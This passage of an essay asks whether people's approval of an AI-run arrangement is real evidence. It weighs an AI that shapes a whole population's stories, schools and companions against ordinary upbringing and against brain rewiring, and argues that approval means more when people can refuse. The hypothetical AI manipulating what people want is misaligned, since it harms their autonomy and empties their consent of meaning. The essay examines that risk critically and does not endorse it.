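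Anna's opinion is less decisive than it seems. English prisoners lowered their idea of safety to fit their surroundings, and the prisoners who told van der Kaap-Deeder's team that choice mattered little may have benefited from having choices anyway. An AI that shaped the stories, schools and companions of a whole population would have far more influence over what people wanted. Greenblatt counts it as killing people if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve of it. Ordinary upbringing also shapes what people want, and nobody calls that death, so somewhere between upbringing and rewiring, an AI's influence would make a person's approval worthless as evidence.

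People's approval of the arrangement would be better evidence if they had a real chance to refuse it. Someone who could try it for a year, live outside it for another and then choose would be a good judge of it. A permanent choice would also bind her grandchildren, who would never have had the chance to compare.
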